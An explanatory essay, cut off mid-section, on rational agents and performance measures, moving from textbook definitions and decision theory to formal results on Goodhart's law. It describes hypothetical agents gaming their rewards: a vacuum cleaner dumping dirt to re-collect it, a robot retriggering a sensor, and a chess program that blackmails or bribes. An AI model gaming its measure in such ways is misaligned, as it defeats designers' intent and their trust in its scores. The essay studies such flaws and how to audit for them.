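# Rational agents and their performance measures: why flawed measures get exploited and how to check them first

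## What a rational agent and its performance measure are

In artificial intelligence, a rational agent is a system that picks the available action with the highest expected score on a performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and what it already knew. The performance measure is a scoring rule that a designer, user or examiner sets from outside the agent, and the agent's behaviour counts as good or bad by that rule alone. The usual wording of this definition comes from Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a textbook that more than 1,400 schools have used. Universities still teach it, and *Intelligent Agents and Environments*, a set of slides from a spring 2026 course, closely follows the book's second chapter.

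The definition covers how the agent chooses and takes the performance measure as given. If exploiting a flaw in the measure brings the highest expected score, a rational agent exploits it. Finding out whether real systems do this, and what a designer can do about it beforehand, takes experiments and engineering, but some terms have to be defined first.

### Agents, percepts and policies

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and a program takes in files and typed input and acts by writing files or displaying text. The definition is deliberately loose, and *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) extends it to corporations, nations and thermostats. Even a pocket calculator fits, though describing "4" as an action chosen in response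 to "2 + 2 =" does little to help us understand calculators. The definition is a tool for analysing systems, so it doesn't need to sort the world into agents and non-agents.

A percept is what the agent's sensors take in at one moment, and the percept sequence is everything the agent has perceived so far. The agent's choice can depend on that sequence and on knowledge built into the agent, but not on anything it has yet to perceive. A policy is the rule that leads from a percept sequence to an action. The textbook's name for it is the agent function, which Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the book, writes as

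$$f : P^{*} \rightarrow A$$

where $P$ is the set of percepts the agent could receive at one moment, $P^{*}$ is the set of all sequences of such percepts, and $A$ is the set of actions.

Writing a policy out as a table with one row per percept sequence is possible in principle but not in practice. The table for chess would need at least $10^{150}$ rows, and the observable universe holds fewer than $10^{80}$ atoms. Designers instead write or train a compact program, and two programs that work very differently can carry out the same policy. Rationality in the textbook's sense is a property of the policy, so it depends on what the agent does in each situation and not on how its program works.

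### The definition

Four things settle what is rational at a given moment: the performance measure, the agent's prior knowledge of the environment, the actions it can perform, and its percept sequence to date. Russell and Norvig call an agent rational if, whatever percept sequence it has received, it picks an action "expected to maximize its performance measure" in the light of that sequence and of its built-in knowledge. As a formula:

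$$a_t^{*} \in \underset{a \in A}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, M(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T) \;\big|\; p_1, \dots, p_t,\; K,\; a \,\big]$$

Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ the last one. The percept sequence is $p_1, \dots, p_t$, the prior knowledge is $K$, and $A$ is the set of available actions. The performance measure $M$ assigns a single number to the environment's whole sequence of states, $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected score, which is the sum of the scores of all state sequences that could follow action $a$, each weighted by its probability given the percepts and prior knowledge. The formula uses an expectation because the agent must act before it learns the outcome. The $\arg\max$ is the action with the largest expected score, or any one of them if several tie. The final score also depends on what the agent does later, so we assume that it continues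 to choose well after $a$.

The measure $M$ scores states of the environment, not the agent's state of mind. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in the textbook's third edition explains that if success meant the agent's own opinion of its performance, an agent could achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself that it had performed perfectly. People do something similar when they decide that they never wanted a prize they failed to win. For this reason, Russell and Norvig (1995) had already insisted on an objective measure "imposed by some authority" in the first edition of *Intelligent Agents*.

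The authority may impose a bad performance measure. The formula takes $M$ as an input and has no term for what the designer intended when writing it.

### Where the definition came from

Russell traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century, the theologian and philosopher Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, arguing that one should act to maximise the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the eighteenth, Daniel Bernoulli replaced external quantities such as money with utility, an internal quantity. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based the theory on axioms. One of them is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, one can describe it as maximising the expected value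 of some utility function. The axioms require only that preferences be consistent, so bad preferences can satisfy them, and the theory still takes the end as given, as Aristotle did.

Moving from people to machines changed where the objective comes from. A person's utility function describes preferences the person already has. According to the textbook, machines have no desires or preferences of their own, so someone else has to supply the objective, and usually has to write it down.

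AI researchers came to base their work on rationality rather than on emulating human thought, which was an obvious candidate when the field took shape in the 1940s and 1950s. In *What Is AI?*, the opening section of the fourth edition's first chapter, Russell and Norvig credit the rational-agent approach with two advantages. First, it is more general than an approach built on correct logical inference, because inference is only one way of acting well. For example, pulling a hand off a hot stove works better as a reflex than as the conclusion of an argument. Second, it is easier to develop scientifically. Rationality has an exact mathematical definition from which engineers can often derive a design that provably meets it, which is largely impossible when the target is human behaviour. They compare this to the history of flight, in which engineers succeeded once they stopped imitating birds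 and studied aerodynamics.

However, a proof that a design maximises $M$ is useful only to the extent that $M$ is worth maximising.

### A vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt

The textbook's running example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B, each either clean or dirty. The agent perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. The version used here adds one action, dump, which puts a load of collected dirt back on the agent's square. Both squares start dirty, the agent starts on A, and the run lasts ten steps.

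Suppose the designer gives the agent one point each time it cleans a dirty square. An agent that sucks on A, moves right and sucks on B scores 2 in three steps, and then no dirt remains. An agent that stays on A and alternates between sucking and dumping picks up dirt at steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and scores 5. No policy can score higher, because a square has nothing left to suck up just after the agent has cleaned it, so at least one other action must come between any two that score. Dumping is therefore rational under this measure, even though it leaves both squares dirty, as they were at the start.

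Suppose the agent instead earns one point for each clean square after each step. The policy that cleans both squares earns 1 point after each of the first two steps and 2 points after each of the other eight, for a total of 18. This is also the maximum, because the agent needs a step to reach B. The policy that alternates between sucking up dirt and dumping it on A earns 1 point after each odd step and none after each even step, for a total of 5.

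| Policy over ten steps | Score for dirt sucked up | Score for clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A, clean B, then do nothing | 2 | 18 |
| Stay on A, suck and dump in turn | 5 | 5 |
| Clean A, clean B, then dump and suck on B | 5 | 14 |

The agent in the last row leaves a much cleaner floor than the one that never moves off A, but both get the same score on the first measure.

Russell and Norvig draw from the example the general rule that a measure should be designed around what one wants to achieve in the environment, not around how one thinks the agent should behave. The designer wants a clean floor, and sucking up dirt is how the designer expects a good cleaner to get it. Sucking up more dirt means a cleaner floor as long as dirt can only leave the floor. Without the dump action, the highest possible score for dirt sucked up is 2, and every policy that reaches it ends with both squares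 clean. The measure is flawed even then, but the agent can exploit the flaw only once it can dump dirt and suck it up again.

In 1995, Russell and Norvig suggested the amount of dirt cleaned up in an eight-hour shift as a plausible performance measure. They mentioned its flaw only in a footnote, which described a clever agent that brings in a load of dirt each morning to clean it up. By the third edition of their textbook, the warning had moved into the main text, along with the dumping example and the general rule.

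### What the better measure leaves out

Counting clean squares removes one flaw but does not penalize movement. The textbook's simplest cleaner follows the rule "if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, move to the other square". In the ten-step run it also scores 18, even though it spends the last seven steps shuttling over a clean floor. One of the alternative measures on Roli's slides subtracts a point per move. Under that measure, the shuttling agent makes eight moves and scores 10, while an agent that stops once the floor is clean scores 17. The same agent in the same world is therefore rational under one measure and irrational under another. Russell and Norvig suggest similar penalties for electricity use and noise.

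Deciding how to add up performance over time is harder. An agent that keeps one square clean for all ten steps scores 10, and so does an agent that keeps both clean for five steps and neither for the other five. In the textbook's version, one agent does a mediocre job all the time while another cleans energetically but takes long breaks. Russell and Norvig compare this to choosing between an economy where everyone lives in moderate poverty and one where some live in plenty and others are very poor. They leave the question to the reader, but a designer can't leave it open, because any formula for $M$ settles it, often without the designer noticing.

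The performance measure gives points only for the squares, so an agent that could push its dirt into the hallway would lose nothing by doing so.

### Goal, measure and internal goal

The phrase "the agent's goal" can refer to three different things.

The intended goal is what the designer wants, such as a home that is pleasant to live in, whether or not anyone has written it down. Mathematical papers often call it the true reward. The performance measure is the rule that scores the agent, such as one point per clean square per step. An internal goal is something represented inside the agent that the agent's computation works towards, such as a map with certain squares marked as targets for a planning routine.

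An agent can be rational without having an internal goal. The simplest vacuum cleaner chooses each action by applying its rule to its current percept, which has four possible values. Nothing in its program refers to cleanliness or points. Russell and Norvig still count it as perfectly rational when it earns one point per clean square per step over 1,000 steps and loses none for moving, because no other agent has a higher expected score. In 1995, they noted that an agent need not represent goals internally, and that goals simply describe the measure by which people judge its design. Their example was a short program that computes square roots correctly without explicitly representing the standard it meets.

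Other designs do contain an explicit representation of the measure, or of "(a version of)" it, as the fourth edition puts it. That version can differ from the measure used to score the agent. For example, a cleaner trained only in rooms where all the dirt was dark might learn to head for dark patches. It would then fail on a floor covered in pale dust, even if the measure captured the designer's wishes perfectly. The dumping cleaner fails because the measure itself differs from what the designer wanted. Fixing the measure would stop the dumping, but it might not help the cleaner that heads for dark patches.

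The distinction also limits what an observer can infer from behaviour. A program that sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise dumps collects the maximum of 5 points for dirt sucked up, yet it contains no representation of a score or a goal of raising one. A high score reached by an unwanted route is good evidence of a flaw in the measure, but much weaker evidence that the system holds the score as a goal of its own.

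### Rewards, proxies and graders

Nobody has to write that dumping program by hand, because training can find it. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward for what it does, and training makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward. As Russell describes the set-up, the designer supplies a reward function and a discount factor, and the system learns a policy that maximises the expected value of

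$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots$ are the rewards at successive steps and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward is one point per dirty square sucked up. Early in training the agent tries actions more or less at random, and now and then it happens to dump dirt and suck it up again. That pays, so training makes the pair of actions more likely, and a loop can grow out of it that no one intended.

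The reward function here serves as a performance measure, and it is often a proxy, which is a measure used in place of the intended goal because nobody can score that goal directly. The 1995 footnote already gives the reason. The owner wants to know how clean the floor is, but measuring that is harder than weighing the dirt in the bag.

A performance measure also needs a grader to apply it to the agent's work. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a model that rates answers, or a person with a checklist. It can introduce flaws that the written rule does not have. For example, "one point per clean square" is a sensible rule, but if the grader uses a camera to check the squares, a dirty square still earns a point when the camera misses the dirt.

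Gaming the measure, which researchers also call reward hacking or specification gaming, means scoring well in a way the designer did not want. Identifying it requires knowing the intended goal, because a log of actions and points alone cannot show which ways of scoring the designer would have accepted. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the more general observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. In the vacuum world, for example, the amount of dirt sucked up is a fair sign of a clean floor until an agent that can also dump dirt starts to maximise that amount.

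How soon a system exploits a flawed measure depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how capably the system searches for a higher score. An agent acting at random would only by chance spend ten steps dumping dirt and sucking it up again, whereas a search through all ten-step plans would find this strategy immediately. An audit is a deliberate search for such flaws before anyone uses the measure to train or rank a system. Auditing the two-square example takes a minute. The auditor lists every way dirt can move and checks which of them raise the score without leaving the floor cleaner.

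### The standard model and its authors' doubts

The fourth edition, on sale from April 2020, uses the term "standard model" in *What Is AI?* for the arrangement in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine maximises it. Other fields use the same model. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists describe people as maximising utility.

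Russell and Norvig go on to question this in the same pages of *Artificial Intelligence*. An objective is easy to specify fully in chess or in finding the shortest path, where it comes with the task, but hard to specify for a self-driving car. Every journey carries some risk of injury, so a strict goal of safety would keep the car in the garage. A designer has to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for progress and how much the car may annoy other drivers. Even chess is no longer simple if the machine can act beyond the board. Russell and Norvig imagine a program that blackmails its opponent, or bribes the audience to rustle during the opponent's thinking time. They argue that this behaviour would not be unintelligent or insane, because it follows logically from making victory the only objective.

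In a laboratory, they note, an incorrect objective is easy to fix by resetting the system, correcting the objective and trying again. A system already at work in the world can't be reset this way, and they expect the damage to grow with the system's intelligence. They argue for that last claim from examples, and it needs to be tested against proofs and data.

Russell and Norvig prefer machines that remain uncertain about what people want. But they state that for most of the book they assume a correctly specified performance measure, and the fourth edition defines a rational agent in the same words as the third.

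## Judging a choice before its outcome is known

An agent's actual score may be far better or worse than the expected score it based its choice on, but this doesn't change whether the choice was rational.

### The falling cargo door

Russell and Norvig explain this in *Intelligent Agents* with a story about a man walking along the Champs-Élysées. He sees an old friend across the street. There is no traffic nearby and he has nothing else to do, so he starts to cross. Meanwhile, at 33,000 feet, a cargo door falls off a passing airliner, and it flattens him before he reaches the other side. Russell and Norvig doubt that his obituary would read "Idiot attempts to cross street". (The door has a basis in fact, as their footnote cites a 1989 newspaper report on door latches for Boeing 747s.)

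An omniscient agent would know the actual outcome of every action and would have stayed on the pavement. Russell and Norvig call this standard perfection, which means maximizing the actual score, and distinguish it from rationality, which means maximizing the expected score. They reject perfection as a requirement partly out of fairness to agents, but also because no engineer could build an agent to meet it without a way to see the future. The action with the highest expected score depends only on what the agent has perceived and already knows.

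The 1995 edition of *Intelligent Agents* adds a second pedestrian, who carries radar for detecting falling doors or a steel cage strong enough to repel them. This pedestrian would be more successful than the first but no more rational, because we judge each pedestrian by the sensors and actions available to them. Similarly, a clock taken from California to Australia shows the wrong time on arrival, but Russell and Norvig say it is acting rationally because it cannot perceive the trip.

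### Looking before crossing

Russell and Norvig do not extend the clock's excuse to an agent that keeps itself ignorant. Suppose a pedestrian steps into a busy road without looking, so nothing in the percept sequence reveals the truck approaching at high speed. They argue that crossing without looking is too risky to be rational, and that a rational agent would have looked before stepping out.

Some numbers show how the replies work. Suppose that crossing is worth 10 points if the road is clear and minus 1,000 if a car is coming, and that the probability of a car is 2%. The expected score for crossing blind is

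$$0.98 \times 10 + 0.02 \times (-1000) = 9.8 - 20 = -10.2$$

Staying put scores 0, so it beats crossing without looking. The pedestrian can also look first, which loses 1 point for the time it takes, and then cross only if the road is clear. If looking is fully reliable, this option has the highest expected score of the three.

| Option | Score if the road is clear (98%) | Score if a car is coming (2%) | Expected score |
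|---|---|---|---|
| Cross without looking | 10 | −1,000 | −10.2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Look, then cross only if clear | 9 | −1 | 8.8 |

The definition therefore requires the pedestrian to look before crossing, even though looking doesn't get anyone across the road. But in 98 out of 100 crossings, a pedestrian who doesn't look scores one point more than one who does.

Looking is still worthwhile even if it isn't fully reliable. A pedestrian who overlooks one car in twenty loses another point on average ($0.02 \times 0.05 \times 1000$) and has an expected score of 7.8. The probability of a car matters more. If it were below 1 in 1,000, looking would lose more points on average than it saved, and crossing without looking would be the rational choice. Under the definition, ignorance is excusable only if removing it would have lost more points on average than it saved, so a rational pedestrian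 looks for cars when the chance of one is 1 in 50 but doesn't scan the sky for falling cargo doors.

### The value of free evidence

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general result about looking first in 1967. Suppose an agent can choose one of several acts $A_1, \dots, A_n$ now, or it can first make a free observation with possible results $e_1, \dots, e_m$ and then choose. Write $U(A_j \mid e_k)$ for the expected score of act $A_j$ when the result is $e_k$. Then

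$$\sum_{k} P(e_k)\, \max_{j}\, U(A_j \mid e_k) \;\;\geq\;\; \max_{j}\, \sum_{k} P(e_k)\, U(A_j \mid e_k)$$

The agent on the left picks the best act after seeing the result, while the agent on the right has to pick one act to cover every result. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has seen the result can always ignore it and act as it would have otherwise. The left side is larger whenever the result might make a different act better. For the pedestrian, the left side is 9.8 and the right side is 0, so it would be worth giving up as many as 9.8 points for a reliable look.

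According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey had anticipated Good's result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had already published an early version of the argument in 1931.

The proof assumes, among other things, that observing does not change the facts that matter to the choice. On a real road it might, because a driver who sees a pedestrian looking may assume that the pedestrian will wait, and so may not slow down. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes.

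Another assumption is that the agent has exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* considers agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a pedestrian who can say only that the chance of a car is between 0.5% and 5%. Free evidence is not always worth having under the plausible existing decision rules for such agents, although this depends partly on how one thinks they should plan a series of choices. The theorem does have these limits, but they don't excuse a pedestrian who could have looked and didn't bother.

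### Whose probabilities count

The example assumed a 2% chance of a car. Russell and Norvig ask for the action that "is expected to maximize" the measure, but they don't specify whose expectation counts. Suppose a pedestrian is convinced that cars always stop. By the pedestrian's own estimate, crossing without looking has an expected score of 10. If conviction were enough, any foolish act would be rational as long as the agent was convinced it would score well.

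One reply is to use the probabilities that the agent's evidence supports, whatever the agent believes. *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (Smith, 2011) explains that the philosopher Michael Zimmerman does this in his account of moral obligation. His "epistemic probability" is the degree of belief that an agent is warranted in having, given the available evidence. For example, a pedestrian who has often seen cars fail to stop is not warranted in believing that cars always stop.

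However, evidence supports a particular probability only in combination with a starting point, or prior. The textbook defines the prior as the agent's built-in knowledge, which may be wrong. For example, a dung beetle carries a ball of dung to plug its nest, and if someone takes the ball away on the way there, the beetle still makes the movements of plugging the nest. It evolved to assume that the ball would still be there, and it can't revise that assumption. Russell and Norvig require a rational agent to learn from experience, and they expect that with enough of it, the agent's behaviour can become effectively independent of its prior knowledge. This is a good reply for an agent that has many chances to learn and survives its mistakes, but the blind crosser may get only one chance.

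AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the most extreme attempt to do without a designer's guess. It considers every computable environment it could be in, each represented by a program. It discards the programs that don't fit its percepts so far, and gives each remaining program $q$ the weight

$$2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Simpler worlds therefore count for more, and a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times its weight. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all these worlds. Nobody has to tell it how likely a car is.

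But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so choosing a language still means choosing a prior. In a badly chosen language, the shortest programs might describe worlds in which looking left is fatal. An AIXI agent using that language might never look left, and so would never discover its mistake. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that one of the main senses in which AIXI had seemed optimal is subjective, and that every policy is optimal in another of those senses. In their view, this undermined all earlier claims that AIXI was optimal.

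An agent is therefore rational only relative to a prior. A designer can state that prior openly and defend it with evidence, such as a traffic count for the road. The resulting standard still depends on assumptions, but it is enough to criticise a pedestrian who thinks cars always stop.

### Limited time to think

No computer can run AIXI exactly, because its definition requires a calculation that no program can complete. Ordinary agents face a milder form of this problem, which is that they can't find the action with the highest expected score in time.

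In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1953) proposed a model of rational choice for organisms with limited computational ability. In the version published in 1955, he challenged the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has wide knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to calculate which option is best. Schilirò (2018) calls Simon's alternative satisficing instead of optimising. A satisficing agent stops looking when it finds an option that is good enough.

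Suppose a delivery robot stands at the roadside, analysing images from its camera. With no analysis it would overlook every car. Each second of computing costs 1 point and halves the chance of overlooking a car. If the robot computes for $n$ seconds and then crosses unless it has detected a car, its expected score is

$$9.8 - 20 \times 2^{-n} - n$$

This comes to −1.2 after one second, 2.8 after two, 4.3 after three, 4.55 after four and about 4.2 after five. The best time to stop is after four seconds, when the robot still overlooks one car in sixteen. A satisficing robot that tries the options in order and accepts the first one above 4 points would stop after three seconds and lose only a quarter of a point.

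Working out the best stopping time also takes time, and so does deciding whether to work it out. In the 1990s Russell and Devika Subramanian dealt with this regress by judging the agent's program instead of its individual actions. They call a program bounded optimal if no other program that the same machine can run has a higher expected score:

$$l^{*} = \underset{l \in L_C}{\arg\max}\;\; V(l, C, E, M)$$

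Here $L_C$ is the set of programs that computer $C$ can run, and $V$ is the expected score on the measure $M$ when $C$ runs program $l$ in environment $E$. The designer can do the optimising beforehand, so the robot's best program may be "Analyse for four seconds, then cross unless there is a car", even though the robot never calculates an expected score. Finding the best program can be very hard, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, once the problems are hard enough, the program would do at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as the best program does on the original machine.

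Bounded optimality does not penalize an agent for missing an action that its hardware could not have found in time. But its formula still takes the performance measure $M$ as given. If a faster computer can run a program that scores higher by finding and exploiting a flaw in $M$, that program ranks above one that does what the designer wanted.

### What is best and what looks best

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent ought to do what is in fact best or what looks best on the evidence. Much of the debate concerns a medical case that Frank Jackson described in 1991, based on an earlier example by Donald Regan. In Zimmerman's version, which Smith sets out, a physician named Jill is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B will certainly give him a partial cure. On Jill's evidence, drugs A and C each have a 50% chance of curing him completely and a 50% chance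 of killing him. In fact, A would cure him and C would kill him.

| Jill's choice | Possible results and their values | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure (50) or death (−100) | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure (50) or death (−100) | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

Jill knows that B is not the best drug, because either A or C would do better, but she should obviously still give B. Zimmerman argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, and that a conscientious Jill would give B while believing that another drug is in fact best. He concludes that it can't be wrong to do less than what is in fact best, and that Jill ought to do whatever has the highest expected value.

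Smith thinks the argument fails. Zimmerman allows a conscientious person to do something that has a 99.998% chance of being wrong, but not something that is certainly wrong, and Smith sees no good reason to treat the two cases differently. Her main objection is that the argument also works against expected value.

Smith imagines another physician, Harry, whose patient has a moderately serious tremor. He can do nothing or choose between two treatments, and he has no idea how likely the various results are. If he does nothing, the patient could at worst lose the use of a foot. With either treatment, she could lose the use of a hand, which is far worse. A reliable colleague tells Harry only that doing nothing does not maximise expected value. Smith finds it credible that a conscientious Harry would still do nothing, to avoid the worst outcomes. By Zimmerman's reasoning, Harry's choice would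 show that we ought to minimise the greatest possible loss, but a case with even less information would then overturn that rule. Smith concludes that Zimmerman's argument can't establish any of these standards.

One could instead say that Jill objectively ought to give A and subjectively ought to give B. Zimmerman objects that this gives her no single answer to what she ought to do. The objection matters less for someone designing an agent, because Jill can follow only the second instruction. "Give the drug that will cure him completely" is as useless to her as "avoid falling doors" was to the man on the Champs-Élysées. So the textbook's definition doesn't have to settle what moral obligation is. But Harry's case exposes a gap in the definition, which assumes that the agent's prior will supply probabilities. An agent without them can't maximise an expected score.

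Judging acts by their actual consequences is also a problem because we can't say that Jill should have given A without knowing what would have happened if she had. In *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, the philosopher Hajek calls the foundations of this approach "highly dubious" and connects the difficulty to unsettled questions about probability and claims about what would have happened.

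### Judging decisions by their results

People often judge a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran five experiments on this habit. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The average rating was 0.85 when the students read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died.

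The students in Baron and Hershey's study knew the odds, so they learned nothing new from the result about whether the risk was worth taking. Yet across all the matched pairs of cases, they rated decisions 0.70 higher on average when they succeeded. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

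Participants might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with bets settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take \$200 or an 80% chance of \$300, which is worth \$240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he turned it down. His decision to take the \$200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

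The last experiment, with 111 students, included a case where the person with the worse result had made the better decision. Another student drew cards on behalf of both themselves and the participant, and each of them won \$20 for a red card and nothing for a black one. The student could draw from an ordinary deck or from a mystery deck with an unknown mix. In two of the four conditions, the student chose the mystery deck first and then switched. Switching made more sense after a loss, because a black card from the mystery deck is a reason to leave it and a red card is a reason to stay. Yet after two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let this student choose for them and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

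The original study of the heart case had a small sample, but a larger study has since found the same effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the case to 692 people online and told each about only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 among those told that the operation succeeded and 0.68 among those told that it failed. Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants said that outcomes should count. Only 44 said that outcomes should not count, and even they gave an average rating of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Most people may therefore judge decisions by their outcomes more because they think outcomes matter to the quality of a decision than because they fail to follow their own standards.

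A bad result is fair evidence against a decision when we don't know what the decision-maker knew, as Baron and Hershey point out. We can also estimate the odds from the results of a series of similar decisions, but a short series can mislead. At a 2% risk per crossing, someone who never looks has about a 36% chance of crossing fifty times without meeting a car. That person would score 500 points, while someone who looked each time on the same clear road would score 450. Over a thousand simulated crossings, the careful pedestrian would almost always have the higher average score. A tester can therefore estimate an agent's expected score by averaging its actual scores, if there are enough runs to include the rare disasters.

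### When the loophole pays

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot wants it to take parcels across the road and gives it 10 points each time a sensor on the far kerb detects its wheels. The robot crosses safely, then rolls back and forth over the sensor with the parcel still on board, because it correctly expects this to earn points.

This robot is rational under the definition. It looked before crossing, its probabilities were sound, and it found the best action in the time it had. The man hit by the cargo door also made a good choice, and his terrible result was bad luck. The robot had no such bad luck, since everything went as well as expected by its measure. Only the designer has reason to complain, and the fault is in the measure the designer chose.

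A designer chooses a measure before seeing what the agent will do, so this choice is also a decision under uncertainty. We can judge it in the same way, by what the designer could have foreseen and how much effort it would have taken to find out more. If a one-minute audit would have revealed that the robot could trigger the sensor repeatedly, the designer is like the pedestrian who didn't look. If the robot had exploited an obscure hardware fault that no practical test would have revealed, the designer would be more like the man under the cargo door. We can't tell how careful the designer was just from whether an agent has exploited the measure yet.

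## What mathematical results show about optimising a flawed measure

Almost every measure is imperfect, so designers need to know how much the flaws will matter once an agent optimises the measure. Researchers have worked this out for simplified models. In some, optimising a flawed measure still leads to good results, though not as good as the score suggests. In others, the result is no better than chance, or much worse than if nobody had deployed the agent.

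### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law.

Regressional Goodhart arises because a high score on an imperfect proxy is partly due to luck. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team picks players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate usually won't be the best player.

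Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes the proxy to values where nobody has checked how it relates to the goal. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Someone who goes higher to find stronger wind cannot rely on measurements made near the ground once they are above that layer.

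Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' test scores by altering the marks, but the pupils learn nothing more as a result.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. The authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill for the reward, which left more cobras than before. The vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt exploits its measure in the same way.

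The four forms often occur together. *Embedded Agency* says the regressional form seems the easiest to beat, because a designer can correct for luck with Bayes' rule. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because a system's behaviour can change sharply and with little warning as it becomes more powerful.

### When selection still helps

The regressional form has a simple model. Each option has a true value $V$, and the proxy adds an error $X$ that is independent of it:

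$$U = V + X$$

Suppose $V$ and $X$ both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since they contribute equally to the spread of scores, an option that scores $u$ has an expected true value of $u/2$. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. Proxy scores are $\sqrt{2}$ times as spread out, so the best of 100 options scores about 3.5 on the proxy on average and has an expected true value of about 1.8.

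The score of 3.5 overstates the chosen option's true value. But an option picked at random has an average true value of 0, and even choosing by a perfect measure would have yielded only 2.5, so choosing by the flawed proxy achieves about 70% of the possible gain. Searching more options also continues to help, as the highest-scoring of 10,000 options has a true value of about 2.7.

Suppose a different grader scores 999 options in 1,000 exactly right. The other triggers a fault that adds a bonus of at least 100 points, unrelated to the option's quality, and the bonuses vary so widely that the largest is nearly always far ahead of the next. Among 100 options, there is a 90% chance that none triggers the fault, in which case the highest-scoring option is the best one. Among 10,000 options, about ten trigger it, and the highest-scoring option is the one that received the largest bonus.

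| Number of options | True value of the winner, normal error | True value of the winner, faulty grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

A tester who compared the graders on batches of 100 options would choose the faulty one, and that would be the right choice as long as nobody used it to choose from much larger batches.

### Heavy-tailed errors

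The faulty grader's errors are an example of a heavy tail, which means that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve would predict. Normal errors have light tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general result about the difference. If the error is independent of true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[\,V \mid X + V \geq t\,] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

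Here the threshold $t$ represents optimisation pressure. As the agent requires ever higher proxy scores, heavy-tailed errors make the expected true value fall back to that of an option picked at random, because the most likely way to reach a score of 1,000 is one enormous error and an ordinary true value. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit, because an error that large is so improbable that true value has to supply part of the score.

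In this result, the gain from optimising disappears, but the option with the highest score is no worse than a random one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this a weak Goodhart's law, because over-optimising is useless rather than harmful, as it is under a strong Goodhart's law. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which law applies.

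Kwa and colleagues wanted to know what this means for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers train a language model to score well with a reward model, a neural network that they have fitted to people's judgements. They usually penalise the language model for departing from its original behaviour, so that training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

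where $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a measure of how much the two policies' outputs differ in probability, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. One might hope that a model close to the original can't do much damage to the measure.

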